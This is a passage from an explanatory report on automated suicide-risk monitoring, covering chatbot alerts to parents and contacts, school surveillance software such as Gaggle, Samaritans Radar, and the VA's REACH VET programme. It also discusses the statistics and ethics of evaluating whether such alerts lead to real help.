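A parent or partner may be the cause of someone's distress. If a teenager writes that her stepfather hits her and she wants to die, an alert to him could put her in more danger. Leaving the conversation out of the alert helps only a little, since the alert still reveals that she has been confiding in a chatbot. Confidentiality matters to people in this position. In *Understanding the Profile and Needs of Abused Men*, a study of a British domestic violence helpline, 65.1% of callers said they would not have called if it had not been confidential.

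Teenagers don't usually confide in their parents about self-harm or suicidal thoughts, even when the parents are loving. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors* cites studies in which 69% to 80% of those who told anyone told a friend, while far fewer told a parent (27%) or a mental health professional (10%). ChatGPT and Meta still have good reasons to alert parents, because a parent can lock away medicines or drive to a hospital, and a 15-year-old friend should not have to manage an emergency. Some of the experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) also favoured telling parents about suicide risk, as a counsellor would. Outside a crisis, they preferred practical help to parental alerts.

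Adults who choose their own contact face a different obstacle. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman warned that suicidal people often feel like a burden. Someone who feels this way may see a notice to a friend as one more imposition. Lockman also told NPR that a chatbot cannot replicate how a trained clinician helps a patient work out whom to name, though she still thought the feature could be another chance for human support.

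The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues supports Lockman's concern. The most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone, while 40.1% had nobody they trusted to talk to. Many people therefore have someone who could help and are trying to protect that person.

They may be wrong about how that person would feel. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help, though these did not involve suicidal crises. In their own survey, participants whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). Suggestions to contact a professional or crisis service had no detectable association with contacting a professional. This is only a correlation, but it supports encouraging users to contact someone themselves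 before a company does it for them.

A willing friend may still not be enough. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a person trained to assess suicide risk and get them into care. A sister who receives a text message doesn't have that training and, in most cases, has no clinic to call.

### School monitoring software

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that Gaggle sent schools in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds non-issues, including over 200 caused by homework.

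Being right in a third of alerts is not bad by the standards of hospital early warning scores. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff check flags before schools see them, so a person had presumably read many of the homework alerts. But each mistaken alert reached a teenager's school. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health". It also deleted photographs by students in a photography class, who then had to show the principal that the pictures contained no nudity.

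Gaggle alerts flagged about 10% of students in Vancouver, Washington, in a single year, and about one in four at one arts school, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. A counsellor there said even false alarms were useful because they let her meet students she did not know. That is a fair point when the alert leads to a friendly chat with a counsellor.

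In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican, replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle, the school's monitoring software, flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a careful reviewer could have done little once the school had the alert. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the software and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

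Alerts about self-harm can also lead to involuntary hospitalisation. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 such cases, or about one for every seven alerts. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic. Some of the 72 cases may have involved serious danger, but the figures do not show how many.

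School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those students would otherwise have died, saving them justifies 200 needless conversations about homework. But a count of detected threats does not show how many would have led to harm, or how many a teacher or friend would have noticed anyway. No one needed to arrest the Tennessee girl to gain that benefit, because a counsellor could have asked her what she meant.

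A correct flag can also do harm, because it creates a record of a person's worst moments. While investigating school monitoring, reporters from the Associated Press and the Seattle Times accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Anyone with the link could read them, Newsday reports.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar, the best-known failure of suicide monitoring, ran for nine days after the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched it on 29 October 2014. It scanned tweets for words and phrases that suggested someone was struggling. Twitter users could sign up to monitor an account they followed, and Radar emailed them a copy of any worrying tweet it found, with advice on how to offer support.

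Radar monitored people without notifying them or getting their consent. Users with mental health problems objected that it would make them censor their tweets and so lose a place where they found support. They also pointed out that a bully could use it to learn when a victim was at their weakest. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015.

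At first the charity had argued that the tweets were already public. ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* recounts that the charity offered an opt-out list, but people had to know about Radar to ask to join the list. The legal scholar Paul Bernal replied in *Samaritans Radar* that the charity had misunderstood privacy, and Bernal (2014) listed the risk of driving vulnerable people off Twitter among the objections. A tweet that anyone can find is different from one that software picks out and sends to a particular person. That December the data protection regulator wrote to Samaritans, concluding that Radar had broken the law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) published the letter.

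Radar closed before anyone could tell whether it would have saved lives. Its failure is also more relevant to a general chatbot, whose users came for help with something else, than to a service like Cerebral, whose patients have asked clinicians to look after them.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A monitor can be accurate overall and still wrongly flag some groups of users much more often than others. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users write in a dialect that the monitor handles poorly, and it wrongly flags 5% of their safe conversations but only 0.5% of everyone else's. Overall specificity would be 99.3%, but the dialect's users would receive about a third of all false flags.

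Mistakes like this can arise wherever the training examples don't represent the people using the service. Teenagers say they are "dead" when something is funny, and a phrase that signals despair in one language may be a common exaggeration in another. The monitor may also miss real danger in those groups if they express it in unfamiliar words.

Even if error rates were equal, false flags would hurt Black or disabled people more if police visits go worse for them, as 988 warns. An operator that sends police should therefore raise the threshold for everyone to the level this risk requires, or change the response.

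To find such gaps, an operator has to test each group separately. If one language needs about 3,000 safe conversations, as in the earlier calculation, ten languages need about 30,000, and clinicians who speak each language would need to read them.

### What each safeguard costs

Letting users choose whether to take part resolves the main objection to Radar. But most people never change a setting, and those who need help most may have nobody to name as a contact. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, AI was the only source of support for 16.3%, and 70% of that group had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. Operators could let such users name a crisis service instead of a friend, if a service agreed to take the calls.

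Telling users before alerting anyone gives them a chance to explain a joke or call for help themselves. Clinicians interviewed for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* similarly tell military clients when hospital might become necessary and promise that it will not come as a surprise. But a warning takes time, and the user can respond by logging off, denying everything or acting sooner. Warning the user would also be reckless when someone else is in danger, as in the Florida analyst's case.

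A short alert without the conversation protects secrets such as an affair, a pregnancy or a user's sexuality, but the recipient has to guess how serious the danger is. One expert in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* suggested adding a level of risk and advice on how to raise the subject. A parent would then know how quickly to act without seeing what the teenager wrote.

Users who can choose who receives their alerts can avoid an abusive parent or partner, although a controlling partner might insist on being the contact. Teenagers would benefit most from a choice, since their alerts now go to whichever parent has linked an account. Letting them name an aunt or a school counsellor instead would cover some teenagers who refuse to link with a parent, but some capable parents would not learn that their child is in danger.

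Sending health workers avoids much of the risk of a police visit. Chin (2024) argues in a law review that police should have no part in responding to mental health crises. *'In safe hands'* (Kuehl, Gordon and Every-Palmer, 2024) describes a compromise tried in New Zealand, in which police, ambulance and mental health staff attend emergency calls together. This puts police on hand if someone has a weapon, along with a person who knows how to talk to someone in distress. But where no such team is on duty at 3 a.m., an operator that refuses to call the police may have nobody to send.

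## How can one show that a monitor leads to real help?

To show that a monitor helps people, an operator has to compare the people it flags with similar people who got no alert. Counts of flags and response times don't measure whether anyone is better off. Most operators have far too few users to detect an effect on suicide attempts or deaths, so they have to rely mainly on earlier signs, such as whether a responder reached the person.

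A monitor's accuracy does not show that it leads to help either. Kosmidis and colleagues explain that a predictive model estimates who is likely to come to harm under the care people already get, not what would change if clinicians acted on its output. They searched nursing-related research from January 2015 to June 2026 and found only ten studies that measured the effect of acting on such a model.

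### A ladder of measures

| Measure | What an operator needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flag raised | The monitor's log | The count rises when the threshold falls, even if no more people are in danger |
| Alert opened | Time stamps | Staff can click and do nothing more |
| Flag judged correct | Trained readers | It leaves out everyone the monitor missed |
| Person reached | Notes from responders | A voicemail may count as contact |
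| Care changed | Health records or a survey | More appointments may not mean better care |
| Harm averted | Records of attempts and deaths, and a comparison group | People flagged at their worst tend to improve anyway |

A chatbot company can measure the first three from its own systems. It needs responders to report back to know whether anyone reached the user, and a parent or friend is unlikely to do that unless the alert asks for a reply. A health service can also see changes in care, because it keeps the patient's records.

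Acknowledgement times are the easiest figures to improve without helping anyone. If a service promises to acknowledge every alert within five minutes, a worker on a busy night can click on each alert as it arrives and start telephoning three hours later, and the service will still meet its target every time.

Judgements of correctness can also mislead because a reviewer who knows that a conversation got a high score may look harder for danger in it. A fairer check would mix flagged and unflagged conversations and hide the scores.

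### Why attempts and deaths are rarely feasible outcomes

Suppose that 1 in 200 flagged people attempt suicide within 30 days, and that alerts reduce this by a fifth, from 0.5% to 0.4%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many people in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.003984) / 0.001² ≈ 70,000

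Here p₁ and p₂ are the two attempt rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With 70,000 people in each arm, the expected counts would be 350 attempts without alerts and 280 with them. Chance typically shifts the gap between these counts by about 25, so a gap of 70 would usually be detectable. In a trial a tenth of the size, the expected gap would be only 7, and chance would typically shift it by about 8.

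The trial would need about 140,000 people across both arms. At 27 flags a day, Cerebral would take 14 years to find that many, even if every flag concerned a different patient. ChatGPT has enough users at risk to fill such a trial within days, but OpenAI seldom learns who later attempts suicide.

The calculation also assumes that alerts cut attempts by a fifth across everyone flagged. If responders reach only 42% of people, as in the second Sona group, and cut attempts by a fifth only among those they reach, attempts fall by 8.4% overall. Detecting that would take about 424,000 people per arm.

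Reaching someone is much more common, so it is far easier to study. About 300 people per arm would be enough to detect a rise in the share reached from 31% to 42%, the rates in the two Sona groups. A small telehealth company could run a trial of that size, for instance to test whether adding a text message to a phone call reaches more people.

### REACH VET

The largest test of acting on suicide-risk flags is REACH VET, a programme that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced across its health system in 2017. Its model uses health records, not conversations. Once a month it ranks the suicide risk of everyone who has had VA care in the past two years, using 61 variables such as earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses, medication and emergency visits.

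The programme lists the top 0.1% of patients at each medical facility. In a typical month of 2018, the national list had about 6,300 of 6.3 million patients (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025, *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*). Because the programme selects a fixed share of patients, each facility can predict its workload. At seven facilities that the US Government Accountability Office studied for *Veteran Suicide* (2022), the June 2021 lists had 16 to 46 names.

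A coordinator at the facility has a week to choose and notify a clinician for each veteran. The clinician then has a week to review the veteran's care, contact the veteran, explain the raised risk and discuss further help. If the veteran appears again the next month, the clinician decides whether another call is necessary. This timetable may suit a risk that lasts for months, but it would be far too slow to respond to a farewell message.

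Staff did not carry out all these steps at first. The table combines figures from the programme's first evaluation, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), with later figures from McCarthy's slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. The last row follows from the two above it.

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
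|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the listing | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Someone tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Share of those attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Share of all listed veterans reached | 32% | 61% | 88% |

Coordinators' acknowledgements and the success rate of contact attempts are both misleading measures of how many veterans staff reach. In March 2017 the acknowledgement rate was 87%, but staff had reached fewer than a third of the listed veterans. By December 2018 the share reached had nearly doubled, although the success rate of contact attempts had fallen slightly.

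### Did REACH VET change care, attempts or deaths?

Veterans enter the top 0.1% when their records look worst, often soon after an attempt, and many would improve without any help (*regression to the mean*). To account for this, McCarthy and colleagues ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find veterans whom the programme would have listed had it existed. They also followed veterans in the next risk tier, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, who were never listed.

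The table shows how the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before they entered their tier to the six months after.

| | Top 0.1% | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

Using a *triple difference*, the estimated fall in suicide attempts under REACH VET is 2 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 10 points. The triple difference subtracts the 7-point fall among similar veterans before the programme existed, as well as the changes in the next risk tier.

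After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers estimated a fall of 5 points, which they describe as a 5% reduction. Age and sex hardly change in a year, so adjusting for them would normally make little difference when comparing people with their earlier selves. The jump from 2 to 5 points suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model.

The count of attempts is also uncertain because it relies on staff reports. McCarthy notes that such reports identify only about one in three suicides among VA patients, and staff may miss many attempts too. Staff probably learn of more attempts when they have closer contact with patients, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

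The changes in care were modest. Over six months, REACH VET was associated with about one extra completed outpatient appointment for every three veterans and one fewer psychiatric admission for every twelve. Emergency visits fell slightly. The share of veterans who got a new *safety plan*, a written plan for coping with a suicidal crisis, rose by 3.6 percentage points, or 7.7 after adjustment.

Neither evaluation found fewer deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed veterans for up to two years. At 12 months the estimated risk of suicide was 25% higher with the programme, with an interval from 6% lower to 67% higher. At 24 months it was 8% lower, with an interval from 32% lower to 24% higher. These results are compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or some harm. Dent and colleagues calculate that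 they would have needed about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many as they had, to detect a 10% difference at 12 months.

REACH VET could not have greatly reduced VA's total number of suicides even if it had saved everyone it flagged. In the months Harris and colleagues studied, an average of 179 VA patients died by suicide each month, and only 3.4 of them (about 2%) were in the top 0.1% that the programme flagged.

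The model was better at finding people who would attempt suicide. About 5.2% of the listed veterans attempted or died by suicide within 30 days. At that rate, a trial would need only about 6,500 people per arm, roughly one month's list, to detect a fall of a fifth. VA could have run one. But according to *Learning health systems*, it was already introducing the programme nationally, so its planned evaluation compared ways of helping facilities adopt it. The evidence on outcomes comes from two observational studies by VA staff, including McCarthy, who had helped develop the original model.

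### Criticism and revision of REACH VET

Staff often already knew the veterans on the list. GAO found that 72% of listings between February 2017 and June 2021 were repeats, and more than 1,400 veterans appeared over 20 times. Officials at all seven facilities said most of the listed veterans were already in care. But 76% of listed veterans had no earlier high-risk mark in their records, so the programme may have changed how staff saw them.

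In Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), some coordinators said that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who did not respond. Ronald Kessler, who helped refine the model, said that another model, applied to recently hospitalised patients, would find three times as many of the people who die by suicide for the same money and effort.

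The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by the newsroom The Fuller Project, revealed that VA's model gave extra weight to being white and male but ignored military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. About one in three women veterans tell VA that they experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men. VA replied that it had considered this trauma but left it out because other variables predicted suicide better. The variable could matter for women and still add little to overall accuracy, because more than nine in ten of the veterans in the evaluations were men.

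VA began using a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It includes sexual trauma and partner violence and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes 650 predictors and better identification of people at risk. Better identification does not show that more of those people get help that works, and this was hard to establish for the first version.

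### Testing a monitor before launch

An operator can begin with *silent running*, in which the monitor scores live conversations but sends no alerts. This shows how many flags reviewers would get and at what hours, while the operator can still change the threshold. The people who would have triggered alerts can later serve as a comparison group, much like the veterans from 2014 and 2015.

In VITAL-MD, a trial at four South Korean hospitals, software calculated each patient's risk from the start, but only a research coordinator could see the scores until the hospital switched to the new system (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*). During this silent running, staff kept using their ordinary early warning scores. A chat service may have no such backup, so before it starts silent running, it needs a rule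 for what researchers do if they come across a farewell message.

A simple random sample, like the one in the Ash audit, includes few of the people a monitor misses. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 conversations a day, 21 of the 99,400 conversations below the threshold involved risk. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those 99,400 at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding any of the 21.

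Sampling more heavily just below the threshold works better. Reviewers might read one in ten of the conversations there and one in 1,000 of those with very low scores. Each missed person they find then counts as ten people in the first group and 1,000 in the second. The estimate will still be rough, because finding one more person among the very low scores adds 1,000 to it.

### Comparing two kinds of alert

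Once the monitor is live, an operator can randomly vary the alert, as Vanderbilt did with its pop-up and icon. One parent might get a text message and another a phone call, or one reviewer might see the worrying sentence first and another the whole conversation. The operator can then learn what works without denying anyone a response.

Randomising the delay is harder to justify, and makes sense only where either response time would be acceptable. For users who express hopelessness but mention no plan, an operator could compare calling the same evening with calling the next morning. The operator should not delay a response to someone who has written "I've written the letters".

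An operator can also randomise how far down the list of scores responders go. VA did this with STORM, a tool that scores the risk of overdose and suicide-related events among patients with opioid prescriptions. At first, medical centres had to review the care of the top 1%. The *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes how VA randomly assigned each centre to extend the reviews to the top 5% after either nine or fifteen months. For the six months in between, evaluators can compare patients in the added 4% at centres that have extended the reviews with similar patients at centres that have not.

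### Stepped rollout and the VITAL-MD trial

In a stepped rollout, sites start using the monitor one after another in random order, as groups of wards did in the SCREEN trial. VITAL-MD used this design from April 2025 to March 2026 to test DeepCARS, software that uses four vital signs to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. All four hospitals gave usual care in the first of five 2.4-month phases, and one switched to DeepCARS at the start of each later phase. An independent statistician drew the order, and each hospital learned its switch date a month ahead.

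This design compares each hospital with its own past and with hospitals that have not yet switched. If cardiac arrests fall everywhere in spring, the hospitals still waiting will show it. The trial leaves out patients from the week around each switch because some of them would have had both kinds of care.

Kim and colleagues also tried to isolate the software's effect. The hospitals added no staff and did not require any particular response to an alert. Each hospital's threshold produced about as many alerts as its existing system, so a benefit could not come simply from more alerts. However, because the response was optional, a poor result might reflect how staff responded rather than the software.

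The main analysis covers patients whose score crossed the threshold at least once, whether or not staff could see it. The researchers expected about 7,000 such patients among nearly 73,000 admissions. They assumed, optimistically, that 6.7% would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and 4.0% with DeepCARS, a fall of 40%. Detecting a fall of 16%, like the reduction in deaths at Kaiser, would take nearly 16,000 high-risk patients even in a simple trial that randomised individuals. So if the first findings in 2027 are inconclusive, they would not show that the software is useless.

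Analysing only people above the threshold can also bias the results. Alerts may prompt nurses to check vital signs more often, so more patients with mild illness would cross the threshold and the average outcome would look better. VITAL-MD guards against this by also analysing all patients. A chat service would have to analyse all its users too, because its flagged group could shrink. If users learn about the monitor and stop writing about suicide, an analysis of flagged users alone would miss them.

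A telehealth company could copy the design by switching on alerts clinic by clinic, and a chatbot company could do it country by country. With only four sites, though, an unrelated event at one site, such as a celebrity's suicide in one country, could distort the result.

### Is it ethical to withhold an alert?

Withholding some alerts can be justified because nobody knows whether they do more good than harm. In Wilson's kidney trial, patients at two hospitals died more often when their clinicians got alerts, and no one would have noticed without a control group. Running an untested monitor on everyone is also an experiment on its users, but nobody learns from it whether the alerts help.

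The argument against randomising responses is that an operator who reads a clear statement of intent knows that a particular person may die tonight, and uncertainty about average effects is a poor reason to do nothing for that person. The arguments for and against randomising apply to different flags, so researchers can respond to every explicit plan and randomise only where informed people disagree about whether to intervene.

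Limited staffing makes randomising easier to defend. The service in the earlier example got 600 flags a day and had time to read 192. It could read the highest-scoring flags first and choose the last 40 by lottery from those scoring just below. The same number of people would get a review, and those who lost the draw would form a fair comparison group. An operator unwilling to use a lottery could use regression discontinuity, as Stanford did.

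Consent is a harder problem. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes a trial that automatically assigned outpatients at raised risk to either an offer of extra help or usual care with no contact. Asking for consent first would have meant contacting the usual-care group. But those patients had clinicians and could still use any normal service. VITAL-MD's ethics boards waived individual consent partly because standard care continued. A chatbot user who has confided in nobody else may get only a banner as usual care, so the same waiver would be much harder to justify.

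Any such trial also needs outsiders who can stop it. VITAL-MD's independent safety board checked three times whether cardiac arrests had increased compared with those in the same season of earlier years. A rise of more than 50% would trigger a review. That limit is high, since a 30% rise would be serious harm but would not trigger one. Staff at the hospitals' regular meetings on deaths could also report concerns to the board at any time.

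### What operators would have to publish

Outsiders could judge a monitor from these figures, broken down by age group and language where the numbers allow:

- how many people it monitors, and how many it flags, counting each person once
- the share of flags that reviewers judge correct, and the definition they use
- an estimate of how many people at risk it misses, from a sample below the threshold
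- the median time from message to first contact attempt and the time for the slowest tenth, with nights and weekends shown separately
- the share of all flagged people whom a responder reached
- what happened next, including new care, police visits, complaints and alerts that nobody answered
- the date of every change to the model or threshold

The Markup reports that the VA tracks patients and outcomes in a monthly dashboard but told The Fuller Project it would share the data only in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

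Companies have published parts of this list. Cerebral reported the accuracy of CMD-1's flags and its triage times, and OpenAI reported a count of police referrals. The Sona study went further and reported the share of people clinicians reached, but its participants were research volunteers, who may be easier to reach than ordinary users. The referral totals that some US states require won't show whether anybody got help.

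If an operator published only one of these figures, the most useful would be the share of all flagged people whom a responder reached. Long queues, therapists who are asleep and wrong telephone numbers all lower this share, and clicking on an alert quickly does not raise it. The operator would still need to publish the estimate of missed people with it, because flagging only people who are easy to reach would raise the share.
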